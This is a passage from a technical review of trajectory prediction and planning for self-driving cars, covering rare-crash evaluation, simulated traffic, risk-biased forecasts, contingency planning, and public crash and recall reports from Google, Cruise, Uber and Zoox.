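On SHRP2, the simpler version's error was only 9% higher when a collision was near, much less than the nearly fourfold rise that Wang and colleagues reported. On highD, the German motorway recordings, the error doubled, but from a low level.

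Some highD cases fall into the collision group even though the highD recordings have no crash labels, so "collision" probably doesn't mean that the vehicles hit each other. Ning and colleagues may have sorted the cases by whether two vehicles were on course to collide. If they sorted SHRP2 the same way, the group mixes real crashes with encounters in which a driver braked in time. They don't report a collision miss rate, and the vehicle they predict is again the one carrying the sensors.

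Wang and colleagues' model estimates risk by assuming that the driver keeps a steady speed and steering angle. When Ning and colleagues calculated future risk with a similar assumption, constant speed for everyone, the final error on SHRP2 was 2.56 metres, slightly worse than the 2.51 metres of a version with no risk information. Using the vehicles' true future positions reduced it to 2.16 metres, but a real system couldn't know those positions. When Wang and colleagues added only the risk input to MTR, the collision miss rate rose from 10.3% to 11.3%, and it fell below MTR's only after they added the risk levels. Both increases are small, but they suggest that a crude estimate of danger doesn't help a predictor much.

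### Hard to predict and dangerous are different things

Because so few crashes are available, many researchers instead test models on the most difficult cases in standard datasets. In *SAIL*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined whether the difficult cases are also the dangerous ones. They ranked cases in nuScenes by the final error of an older model, Trajectron++, and separately by collision risk. They measured risk as the inverse of the time to collision at current velocities, so a pair of vehicles two seconds from impact scores 0.5 and a pair ten seconds away scores 0.1.

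They then took the top cases on each list and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists were unrelated and each contained a share $p$ of all cases, this overlap would be

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

| Share of cases on each list | Overlap found | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| Top 15% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Top 10% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
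| Top 5% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

The overlap is about what chance would produce, and it is lower for the top 5%. A car that turns unexpectedly on an empty road is hard to predict but harmless. Rao and colleagues suspect that the riskiest 1% includes cars that are easy to predict because they hold a steady speed while following too closely.

On the 1% of cases with the highest errors, the model reduced the final error after two seconds by 29%, from the previous best of 2.22 metres to 1.58, but most of these cases were no more dangerous than average. On the riskiest 1%, its final error after six seconds was 1.50 metres, 9% lower than QEANet's 1.65.

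Researchers also use unfamiliar situations as a substitute for dangerous ones. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) sorted about 500,000 trajectories from Waymo's data by two kinds of context. One covers the predicted agent's own movement and the road, and the other covers nearby agents, including how quickly they are closing in. Each context has eleven types for every kind of road user. Stoler and colleagues trained MTR on some combinations of the two contexts and tested it on difficult combinations held out of training.

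Errors averaged 5.0% higher than on familiar combinations when both types were familiar but their combination was new, and 14.7% higher when at least one type was new. The test sets were also about 20% more difficult by a simple physical measure, although Stoler and colleagues balanced the scores for difficulty. This experiment comes closest to the missing test of ordinary training, since the model had to handle situations absent from its training data. But every trajectory came from Waymo's recordings, and Stoler and colleagues say that truly safety-critical scenes are absent from recorded datasets. A reckless driver could therefore raise MTR's errors by much more than 14.7%.

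They also extended MTR with a set of small networks that it can combine differently in each context, and trained it to predict how difficult each case is. They report that this reduced the two gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%, but both figures compare the new model's errors on unfamiliar cases with the original MTR's errors on familiar ones. Measured against the new model's own errors on familiar cases, the first gap grew from 5.0% to about 7%, because familiar cases improved more than unfamiliar ones. Absolute errors in final position still fell for both kinds of case.

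### What better forecasts of danger cost elsewhere

In theory, improving forecasts of rare cases can worsen forecasts of common ones. In *Risk-aware Trajectory Prediction by Incorporating Spatio-temporal Traffic Interaction Analysis*, Thuremella, Ince and Kunze (2024) changed the emphasis of training in one of the simplest ways, by weighting examples according to location. They divided each nuScenes map into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and counted how often the closest encounter between a moving vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist happened in each cell. Training examples in the cells with the fewest such encounters received a weight of 1, and those in the cells with the most received a weight of 10.

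The location weights reduced the final error after three seconds from 1.14 to 1.08 metres for vehicles overall, but the error rose slightly, from 2.57 to 2.58 metres, for vehicles travelling faster than 14 metres per second. Thuremella and colleagues then also gave stationary vehicles, 27% of the total, a weight of zero. The error for fast vehicles fell to 2.50 metres, but the error in high-risk locations rose from 1.12 metres with the location weights alone to 1.19.

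Most of the later methods improved predictions in both dangerous and ordinary cases. The table gives the final errors before and after each change. The studies use different forecast lengths, so changes can be compared only within a row.

| Method and recordings | Dangerous, difficult or unfamiliar cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Thuremella and colleagues, both weights, nuScenes | 2.57 m, 2.50 m (fast vehicles) | 1.14 m, 1.09 m (all vehicles) |
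| Stoler and colleagues, Waymo | 5.15 m, 5.01 m (new context types) | 4.33 m, 4.28 m |
| Ning and colleagues, SHRP2 | 2.67 m, 2.51 m (collision group) | 2.45 m, 2.36 m |
| Rao and colleagues, nuScenes | 1.65 m, 1.50 m (riskiest 1%) | 0.86 m, 0.79 m |

The exceptions are small. Rao and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in their two-second test, where their model's minADE on ordinary cases was 0.16 metres, compared with 0.14 for the best earlier model. Among the earlier models, a different one did best on the hardest cases. When Rao and colleagues removed parts of their model one at a time, errors rose on both hard and ordinary cases, so the parts that helped with hard cases weren't harming the rest. But in one-second forecasts, their model had a clearly higher average error than QEANet on low-risk cases, 0.13 metres compared with 0.08.

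Wang and colleagues found a mild trade-off when they varied the weight given to risk prediction in training. Raising the weight from 0.03 to 1 reduced the collision miss rate from 11.3% to 9.3% but increased the average error on hazards without a collision by 5%. They did not test their model on ordinary traffic, so the effect on error there is unknown. They suggest that a future system might switch between an ordinary and an emergency mode, but concede that it is hard to say exactly when a hazard begins.

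Giving hazardous encounters extra weight in training can still make a model overestimate their probability, which displacement errors may not show. In the earlier merging example, 5 drivers in 1,000 fail to brake, and a model with a spare output covers their path only if they make up more than about 2.4% of cases. If training counts each of the five ten times, they become 50 of 1,045 weighted cases, or 4.8%, and the model covers the path. But if the model's probabilities are trained with the same weights, it also gives that path a probability of 4.8%, almost ten times too high. A dataset like Wang and colleagues', in which 38% of events end in a crash, has the same effect on a larger scale. Developers can correct the probabilities after training if they know the true frequency.

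Weighting by location avoids the distortion because the drivers who brake at a busy junction also count ten times, so the relative frequencies at each place stay the same. Thuremella and colleagues also scored their forecasts by likelihood, which reflects the predicted probabilities, and these scores improved both overall and in high-risk locations. But because the weights preserve the frequencies at each place, they do not favour forecasts that cover the rare path at that junction.

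### Generated crashes and crash videos

Simulated crashes would provide far more examples, if the drivers in them behave realistically. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, found that two earlier generators mostly made the other vehicle accelerate into the conflict with hardly any attempt to avoid it. Real drivers usually brake before impact. A predictor trained on the generated scenes might learn to predict that drivers never react, which is the opposite mistake from predicting that everyone will cooperate.

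CrashSim starts from an ordinary nuScenes scene. A model that interprets images and text picks out a vehicle that could plausibly cause a conflict. The system then finds a similar crash among the reconstructed SHRP2 recordings, and a diffusion model generates movements that follow that crash's pattern and timing. Emergency reactions took up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's, and 12% when the system ran without real crashes as a guide.

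Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. They tested planners on it, not predictors, and left for future work how to train on such scenes without making ordinary driving worse. Lane-change conflicts are more common in nuCrash than in real crash statistics because the nuScenes scenes it starts from contain many vehicles side by side.

Video of real crashes is more plentiful. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) introduces 12,600 real crash sequences and 25,600 synthetic ones. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes a smaller set from the dashcam company Nexar, with 1,500 clips of collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. For each dangerous event, labels mark when the collision first became predictable. These labels would help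 separate crashes that a model should have predicted from those that came without warning. But a trajectory predictor needs positions in metres, which are difficult to recover from a single moving camera.

More crash data doesn't guarantee good coverage of unusual crashes, either, because common types of crash can dominate that data just as ordinary traffic dominates driving data. BADAS estimates from dashcam video whether the driver's own car is about to crash. *BADAS* (2025) reports that the version trained on Nexar's 1,500 public clips does much worse on rare types of crash than on common ones, such as collisions between two vehicles.

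The study design closest to the one needed to test Wang and colleagues' argument comes from research on world models, which generate video of how a scene will continue. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) aims to measure the bias that results from learning mostly from drives that ended safely. It uses 100 accident videos and starts a forecast about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before each collision. The model receives the first image and the ego vehicle's path, but no information about what other road users will do. A second test uses 150 clips without collisions to count false alarms. Fifty of these come from the same collection as the accident videos, to check whether a model has merely learned that footage of that kind tends to end in a crash.

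The same design would work for trajectories. Researchers would take a predictor trained only on ordinary recordings and start its forecasts before the dangerous movement begins. They would then compare how often it predicts a collision in encounters that ended in one and in similar encounters that did not. The SHRP2 reconstructions would suit this better than the simulator data, because in SHRP2 human drivers also controlled the vehicles that caused the danger.

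## Experiments in which the vehicle acts on its predictions

A test on recorded crashes would show how often a predictor misses a collision, but not whether a car using that predictor would have crashed. Failing to predict that another driver will keep going does no harm if the ego vehicle would have waited anyway, or if it detects in time that the other car isn't braking. Measuring the harm requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle acts on its predictions and the scene changes in response. Researchers run nearly all of these tests in simulators, so the results also depend on how the simulated drivers behave.

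### Recorded accuracy and driving performance

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) connected eight predictors to two planners in a driving simulator. The predictors ranged from a rule that everyone keeps a constant speed to neural networks that use maps. One planner only avoided the predicted paths, while the other, DESPOT, also allowed for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions. Each experiment ran every predictor in 50 scenes, and the driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness.

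The predictors' average displacement error on recordings from the same simulator had no significant correlation with the driving score. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better with the less accurate predictors, though Tran and colleagues reject that trend as unreliable. When they measured the error during the drives instead, it correlated closely with the driving score. They argue that traffic develops differently when a predictor makes the car brake early than when it makes the car hold its speed, whereas a recording contains only one version of events. They attribute 77% of the mismatch to this effect for the simpler planner and 70% for DESPOT.

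Each correlation has eight data points, one for each predictor. The error and the driving score come from the same drives, so the driving could also affect the error. For example, a car that brakes erratically may make the people around it harder to predict. DESPOT rarely hit anything, so the safety score measured how often the car came within a metre of someone. The study shows that accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to driving performance, but it doesn't show that missed modes cause crashes.

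The paper includes a small test of social prediction, because two pairs of predictors differ mainly in whether they take neighbours into account. With the simulator slowed to about a thirtieth of real speed, so that computing time mattered little, a plain LSTM scored 0.766 and Social LSTM 0.733. A method that looks up similar past trajectories scored 0.692, and its social version 0.677. In real time, the social versions were ahead by 0.005 and 0.004, but computing time mattered more than accuracy there, and the constant-speed rule beat every neural network.

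Later studies found a similar mismatch for the ego vehicle's own planned path. In *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared two of their own planners on nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark. PDM-Open scored 86 out of 100 for matching human drivers' recorded paths but 54 when it drove, while PDM-Closed scored 44 for matching and 92 for driving. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in simulated drives that ended in a collision, compared with 2.0 metres in completed drives.

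### Simulated traffic that makes room

In nuPlan's closed-loop tests, the ego vehicle drives for 15 seconds in a scene from a real recording. It earns points for progress, comfort and keeping a safe time to collision, but its score drops to zero if it causes a collision or leaves the road. The other cars either replay the recording or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that adjusts each car's speed to the car ahead as they drive along the centre of their lanes. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react to the ego vehicle because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model", according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that describes the benchmark.

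Simulated drivers who are too cooperative can hide a fault that the predictor and planner share. Suppose a predictor never forecasts that another driver will keep going, and the simulated drivers always brake. The ego vehicle then merges every time without crashes or delay. A planner with realistic forecasts may wait and lose time. The benchmark therefore ranks the first planner higher, although at the costs used earlier, its crashes in real traffic would outweigh the second planner's delays.

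Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, report that IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early, which flatters planners. They replaced the rule with SMART, a neural network that learned to imitate recorded traffic, and retested 13 planners. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, did much the same with a diffusion model. Both teams used a set of 14 types of difficult scene, and some of their scores were:

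| Planner | Hagedorn and colleagues: IDM, then SMART | Peng and colleagues: IDM, then diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 76, 74 | 75, 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76, 72 | 76, 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates human drivers) | 68, 63 | 69, 76 |
| PlanTF (imitates human drivers) | 59, 58 | 60, 73 |
| Replay of the human driver's path | 69, 64 | 69, 86 |

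The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, lost points in both studies. The imitating planners also lost points in SMART traffic, so the order of the planners barely changed. In the diffusion traffic they gained points, and both moved ahead of PDM-Closed.

The last row suggests a reason for the disagreement. Replaying the human driver's path works well only if the other cars behave much as they did in the recording. Peng and colleagues let only the cars most relevant to the ego vehicle react, while the rest replay the recording, so copying a human probably works better in their version. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) adds that parts of the nuPlan score depend on the recorded human drive, which penalises planners that drive well in a different way. Some of the changes in score may therefore be weak evidence about safety.

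IDM traffic can be impolite. IDM cars don't respond to vehicles in the next lane, so they don't make room for cars trying to merge, and Peng and colleagues show one taking the right of way at a junction without reacting to the ego vehicle. In their tests, the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 2.33% in IDM traffic and 1.45% in their learned traffic, so by that measure the learned drivers were more accommodating.

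A learned traffic model is a trajectory predictor trained on ordinary recordings, so it can have the same gaps as the predictor under test. Hagedorn and colleagues simulate traffic with one such model, SMART, using its most probable movement every half second. If drivers fail to yield in 5 of every 1,000 merges, that failure would never appear in the simulated traffic unless something in the scene made it likely. Even at the true rate, 100 merges would contain only 0.5 failures on average.

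Researchers make the traffic hostile to see more failures. *WorldOcc* (2026) tests planners in recorded traffic, normal learned traffic and adversarial traffic. One planner, Ego-MLP, receives no information about its surroundings, but it scored higher than OccWorld, which does, in both recorded traffic (0.244 against 0.193) and normal traffic (0.241 against 0.191). In adversarial traffic, Ego-MLP scored only 0.065, against 0.184 for OccWorld. Ordinary simulated traffic can evidently hide even a complete lack of awareness of other cars. However, these scores can't be converted into an accident rate, because the experimenters choose how often hostile drivers appear.

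Hagedorn and colleagues also tested lane changes in denser traffic, which they created by adding cars. At the highest density, switching from IDM to SMART cars reduced the score of CaRL, their best planner overall, from 66 to 29, and that of another planner, DTPP, from 73 to 24. CaRL had learned to drive among IDM cars. Two rule-based planners scored highest in the SMART traffic, a simple car-following one with 53 and PDM-Closed with 46 (level with PDM-Hybrid). But according to Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it earned its score by staying in its lane. Each density had only ten scenes, so a single crash can move an average by up to ten points.

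Planners can also train against hostile traffic. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) start with a traffic model trained on recordings and add a label that turns a chosen car into an attacker. To measure an attacker's effect on the ego vehicle, they rerun the scene with that car behaving normally and compare how well the ego vehicle does in the two runs. They then freeze the attackers and train the planner mainly on the scenes where it does worst relative to its original version. A planner trained this way may become overcautious in normal traffic, so they also penalise it for straying far from its original driving.

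### Forecasts biased towards danger

Developers can instead leave the planner unchanged and deliberately make the forecasts it receives pessimistic. In *RAP*, Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022) start with an ordinary predictor that turns random numbers into possible futures. For a given ego plan, they calculate the cost of each future and average the costs of the worst ones. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and at $\sigma=0.95$ it covers the worst 5% of futures.

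They then train a second network to shift the random numbers so that dangerous futures come up more often. If $p$ is the original distribution of futures, $q$ the shifted one and $C$ the cost, the aim is

$$\mathbb E_q[C]=\mathrm{CVaR}_\sigma(C)\ \text{under } p,$$

with $q$ as close to $p$ as possible. An ordinary planner that averages costs over the shifted futures will then act as if it were averaging over the worst cases.

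In the merging example, with a 0.5% chance of a crash that costs 300, the worst 5% of futures include all the crashes, so their average cost is 0.005 × 300 / 0.05 = 30. To give the same average, the shifted forecast has to contain a crash probability of 10%. As long as crashes make up less than the worst share,

$$q_{\text{crash}}=\frac{p_{\text{crash}}}{1-\sigma}.$$

A $\sigma$ of 0.9 makes the crash probability ten times too high. This is roughly the reverse of the effect of a collision penalty in training, where a penalty of 9 made the probability ten times too low.

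Nishimura and colleagues tested the method in a simple simulation with a robot car driving along a road while a pedestrian crosses, either slowly or quickly. After training, they made the pedestrians 25% slower, which made collisions more likely in a way the predictor had never encountered. The danger score, based on time to collision, is better when lower:

| Predictor | Planner | Futures sampled | Danger score |
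|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Averages all futures | 64 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary | Averages the worst futures | 64 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary | Averages the worst futures | 1 | 0.46 |
| Biased | Averages all futures | 64 | 0.34 |
| Biased | Averages all futures | 1 | 0.34 |

With pedestrians at their usual speed, the ordinary predictor and planner scored 0.23, so the biased forecasts prevented about half of the deterioration. The biased forecasts helped most when the planner had time to consider only one future. The experiment directly tests how forecasts affect outcomes, since the first and fourth rows used the same planner with different forecasts. But it involved only one pedestrian and one car, and the score measures danger rather than delay.

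In the merging example, suppose only 1 driver in 1,000 would keep going. The expected crash cost of merging is 0.30, less than the cost of 1 for waiting, so the ego vehicle should merge. The biased forecast raises the expected crash cost to 6, and the vehicle waits needlessly. At $\sigma=0.95$, it waits whenever the risk is above about 1 in 6,000. If no gap in the traffic is that safe, it never leaves the ramp, which is the freezing robot problem again.

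Biased forecasts also score poorly on standard benchmarks. On Waymo's recordings, the best-of-16 final error rose from 3.82 metres to 10.13 metres at $\sigma=0.95$. A developer who chose predictors by distance error would reject the version that made the simulated robot safer.

The method can't produce a future that the original predictor never generates, because the second network only changes how often each future comes up. Nishimura and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be inadequate for extremely unlikely catastrophes. They forecast one agent at a time and so ignore ways people will avoid each other, which makes the forecasts too pessimistic.

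"Risk-aware" can also mean the opposite, that forecasts are pushed towards safety. In *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios*, Wei and Wang (2024) do this by adding a training penalty for trajectories with a high collision risk. They report average errors at least 26.5% lower than those of earlier models in accident scenes. But they measured only the distance from recorded paths, so their result doesn't show whether a car using the forecasts would crash less often.

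### Adjusting to each driver

Distelzweig and colleagues argue that planners that compute all drivers' movements jointly often become overconfident because they assume other drivers will fully comply with the plan. Their method adjusts how much cooperation it expects from each driver based on that driver's observed behavior, whereas a fixed amount of pessimism would apply equally to courteous and aggressive drivers.

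Their system starts with an ordinary forecast for each agent and repeatedly changes the weights of its trajectories. Trajectories that avoid others and make progress gain weight:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}\,e^{cR}.$$

Here $R$ is the trajectory's reward and $c$, between 0 and 1, is the system's confidence that this driver is responding to others. If braking and not braking start out equally likely and the reward for braking is higher by 2, one round of updating raises the probability of braking to 88% at full confidence, but only to 60% at a confidence of 0.2. Confidence falls when the driver's actual movement fits the original forecast better than the cooperative one.

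Distelzweig and colleagues report an 11% improvement over the best earlier planners on difficult lane changes. However, the system can lower its confidence only after the other driver has acted uncooperatively, which is too late if the ego vehicle has already committed to the maneuver.

### One first move for two futures

Contingency planning keeps the ego vehicle from committing itself too early. The planner works out a separate plan for each way the scene may unfold, but all the plans must begin with the same movement. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, survey the field and set out the general problem. In simplified form, with $u^b_t$ for the ego vehicle's action at time $t$ in future $b$, the planner minimises

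$$\sum_b w_b\,J(u^b)$$

on two conditions. Each plan must be safe in its own future, and the actions $u^b_t$ must be identical in all futures until the time $t_b$, when the ego vehicle can tell which future is happening. $J$ is the cost of a plan in delay and discomfort, and $w_b$ is the weight of that future, for example its probability.

For the merge, suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and the ramp ends in 75 metres. The other driver will either brake or keep going, and the ego vehicle needs two seconds to detect which. Until then it stays on the ramp, where it can speed up at 2.5 metres per second squared to the traffic's speed of 20 metres per second, hold its speed, or brake at 3 metres per second squared.

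If the other driver brakes, the ego vehicle speeds up and merges. Otherwise, it must be able to stop before the ramp ends. Stopping from speed $v$ within distance $d$ takes a deceleration of $v^2/(2d)$. After holding its speed of 15 metres per second for two seconds, the ego vehicle has 45 metres left, so it must brake at 15²/90 = 2.5 metres per second squared.

| First two seconds | Delay if the other driver brakes | Braking needed if the other driver keeps going |
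|---|---|---|
| Speed up | None | 5.0 m/s² |
| Hold speed | 0.5 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| Brake | 1.8 s | 0.8 m/s² |

A planner speeds up if it predicts that the other driver will yield, and brakes if it plans for the worst case. A contingency planner limited to comfortable braking of 3 metres per second squared holds its speed, because that is the fastest of the three options that still lets it stop within that limit if the other driver does not yield. Over 1,000 merges in which 995 drivers yield, holding speed loses about 8 minutes in total, compared with 29 minutes for braking. In the five merges where the driver does not yield, stopping takes half as much braking as it would after speeding up.

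The benefit increases if the other driver's choice takes longer to become clear. If it takes three seconds, a vehicle that sped up would need to brake at 10 metres per second squared, about the limit on a dry road, while one that held its speed would need to brake at 3.75. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) describes a planner that calculates the latest moment at which both options are still open and delays its choice until then. In the example, with comfortable braking, that moment comes after 2.5 seconds.

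Contingency planning also makes it less dangerous to underestimate the probability that the other driver won't yield. The plan for that case must be safe however low its predicted probability, so the vehicle still starts by holding its speed. But if the forecast omits that case entirely, the planner doesn't prepare for it and the vehicle speeds up.

A practical shortcut can have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues stress that a system needs a plan for both outcomes as long as the other driver's choice is open, however unlikely one outcome seems. But they also suggest that the system might treat the choice as settled once the probability of one outcome passes a threshold, such as 95%. In the merging example, 99.5% of drivers yield, so a system that applied this threshold to that forecast would treat the choice as settled from the start and drop its plan for the driver who keeps going.

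With several cars nearby, there are too many combined futures to plan for each one. *CoPlanner* (2025) therefore samples several possible first movements and a number of longer futures for each, and chooses a plan that works well across the sampled futures. If 0.5% of futures contained a driver who keeps going, a planner that drew ten at random would include such a future only about 5% of the time. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) estimates the set of positions the other car could reach, learning this set while driving, and keeps the backup plan clear of all of them. This method relies less on a list of likely futures, but if the set is large, the vehicle again drives as cautiously as it would with worst-case safety distances.

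*CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines contingency planning with a predictor designed to keep rare modes. The predictor sorts encounters into three types by how the direction from one vehicle to the other rotates, much like the test of who goes first that Hugenholtz and colleagues used. Each of its six outputs starts from a type of interaction, and an extra training term encourages forecasts to match the recorded type. The planner then computes a short first movement that must be safe in all the predicted modes, followed by a separate branch for each. The first movement lasts longer than the interval between plans, so the vehicle has a safe path to follow until the next plan is ready.

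On Argoverse 2, CogDrive had a miss rate of 12.0%, against 12.6% for the best earlier models in the comparison, and a best-of-six final error of 1.21 metres, against 1.23. On the INTERACTION dataset, its joint final error was slightly lower than the best earlier result, but its average error was 9% higher. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower miss rate to keeping rare but dangerous behaviour in the forecast, but a difference of 0.6 percentage points over all cases could just as well come from better forecasts of ordinary behaviour.

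Huang and colleagues also had CogDrive drive through simulated intersections, and they describe its behaviour as stable and responsive. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to it. A replayed driver brakes only where the recorded driver braked, so one who didn't brake will hit the ego vehicle if it pulls out in front. The simulation can therefore show that the planner runs fast enough, at 40 to 50 milliseconds per cycle, but not how it would handle a driver who decides at the last moment whether to yield.

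## Crash reports and recalls from public roads

Companies and investigators have documented several crashes in which a self-driving car wrongly predicted how others would move, in enough detail to identify which expectation failed. Only one crash clearly happened in part because the software wrongly expected someone to make room. In the others, the software expected people to follow traffic rules, overlooked a collision between two other road users, wrongly predicted that a driver would pull out, or misjudged how an articulated bus bends. Manufacturers wrote many of these accounts and had an interest in describing the crashes as rare.

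### A bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, was about to turn right when it detected sandbags around a storm drain. The lane was wide enough for traffic to pass on the left, and the car had to move into that space to get around the sandbags. DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016) reports that the car was travelling at 2 mph when it hit the side of a bus going straight at 15 mph.

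The software had predicted that the bus would yield. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror, also expected it to yield and didn't intervene. According to Claims Journal, Google suggested that the bus driver had probably assumed the car would stay put, and wrote that "all these assumptions led us to the same spot in the lane". Nobody was hurt. Google then changed its software to predict less often that buses and other large vehicles would yield.

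This crash closely matches the critics' concern and shows that being able to replan does not always help. A car moving at 2 mph needs only about 13 centimetres to stop with comfortable braking, so Google's car could still have stopped shortly before the collision. Either the software kept predicting that the bus would slow down, or it revised that prediction too late.

### Expecting people to follow the rules

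In June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. An oncoming car was traveling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the intersection. The other driver went straight and hit the rear of the Cruise car.

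The software wrongly assumed that a driver in a turning lane would turn. It predicted a collision, but in the wrong place. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software had to choose between two risks and took the one that seemed less likely to cause a serious crash. Cruise also determined that its updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision, so a safe option existed and a better forecast would probably have led the planner to it. The police considered the speeding driver most at fault.

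Expectations about rules also contributed to the death of a woman whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US agency that investigates transport accidents reconstructed the software's forecasts in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

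| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software gave each type of road user a typical goal. It usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it with the traffic. It gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, and the NTSB found that the design did not consider jaywalkers. The software could still use a person's observed speed to predict that they would cross there, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman as one. The software also discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it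 changed her classification. That record would have shown that she was crossing the road.

The software predicted 3.9 seconds before impact that she would continue along the next lane. The car was then 74 metres from the point of impact and moving at 20 metres per second. Under Uber's own limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up, it needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct forecast then would have left plenty of room. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within those limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms.

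But the crash is weak evidence about prediction alone. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated that braking system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

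### Two predicted paths that crossed

The crash that did the most damage to Cruise, in San Francisco in October 2023, involved the assumption that road users avoid one another. A pedestrian crossed against the signal, passed in front of a Cruise robotaxi, and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

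Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a timeline from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the system did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 1.9 seconds later.

In this case, the separate forecasts contained the conflict, but the software did not act on it. A joint predictor trained with a strong collision penalty might have failed differently, by forecasting two paths that stayed apart and so removing that sign of danger.

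People disagree about whether the robotaxi should have anticipated the crash. The technical investigators concluded that it could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman notes that the same investigators listed the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane as a contributing factor. These findings are compatible, because a driver can slow down near a dangerous situation without knowing how it will end. Within days of the crash, Koopman said in Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) that a reasonable driver who sees something very bad happening on the road slows down as a precaution.

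The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was still crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It was doing 18.6 mph when it hit her. If it had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 8 metres further back at that moment, with enough room to stop under moderate braking. When she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, immediate braking would have avoided her completely even without a forecast, but the car sent its first braking command half a second later.

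### Expecting too little cooperation

Zoox, a robotaxi company, had the opposite problem in Las Vegas in April 2025. A car crept out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time when the other driver stopped. The vehicles collided, but no one was injured.

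The forecast was too pessimistic about the other driver, but its confidence may have mattered just as much. If it had still included the possibility that the other car would stop, a contingency planner could have prepared for that too. Zoox found that the fault caused collisions only above 40 mph, which is consistent with stopping distances. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph and 34 metres from 45 mph, so a slower car has more time to correct a wrong forecast.

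Unnecessary braking can also cause crashes. Cruise acknowledged in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) that its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. The causes included inaccurate predictions of what the follower would do next, poorer sensor readings at close range, and mistaken responses to something ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related. Removing false alarms to prevent rear-end crashes therefore addresses a real hazard, although the report does not give the number of collisions caused by prediction errors alone.

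### Errors about how vehicles move

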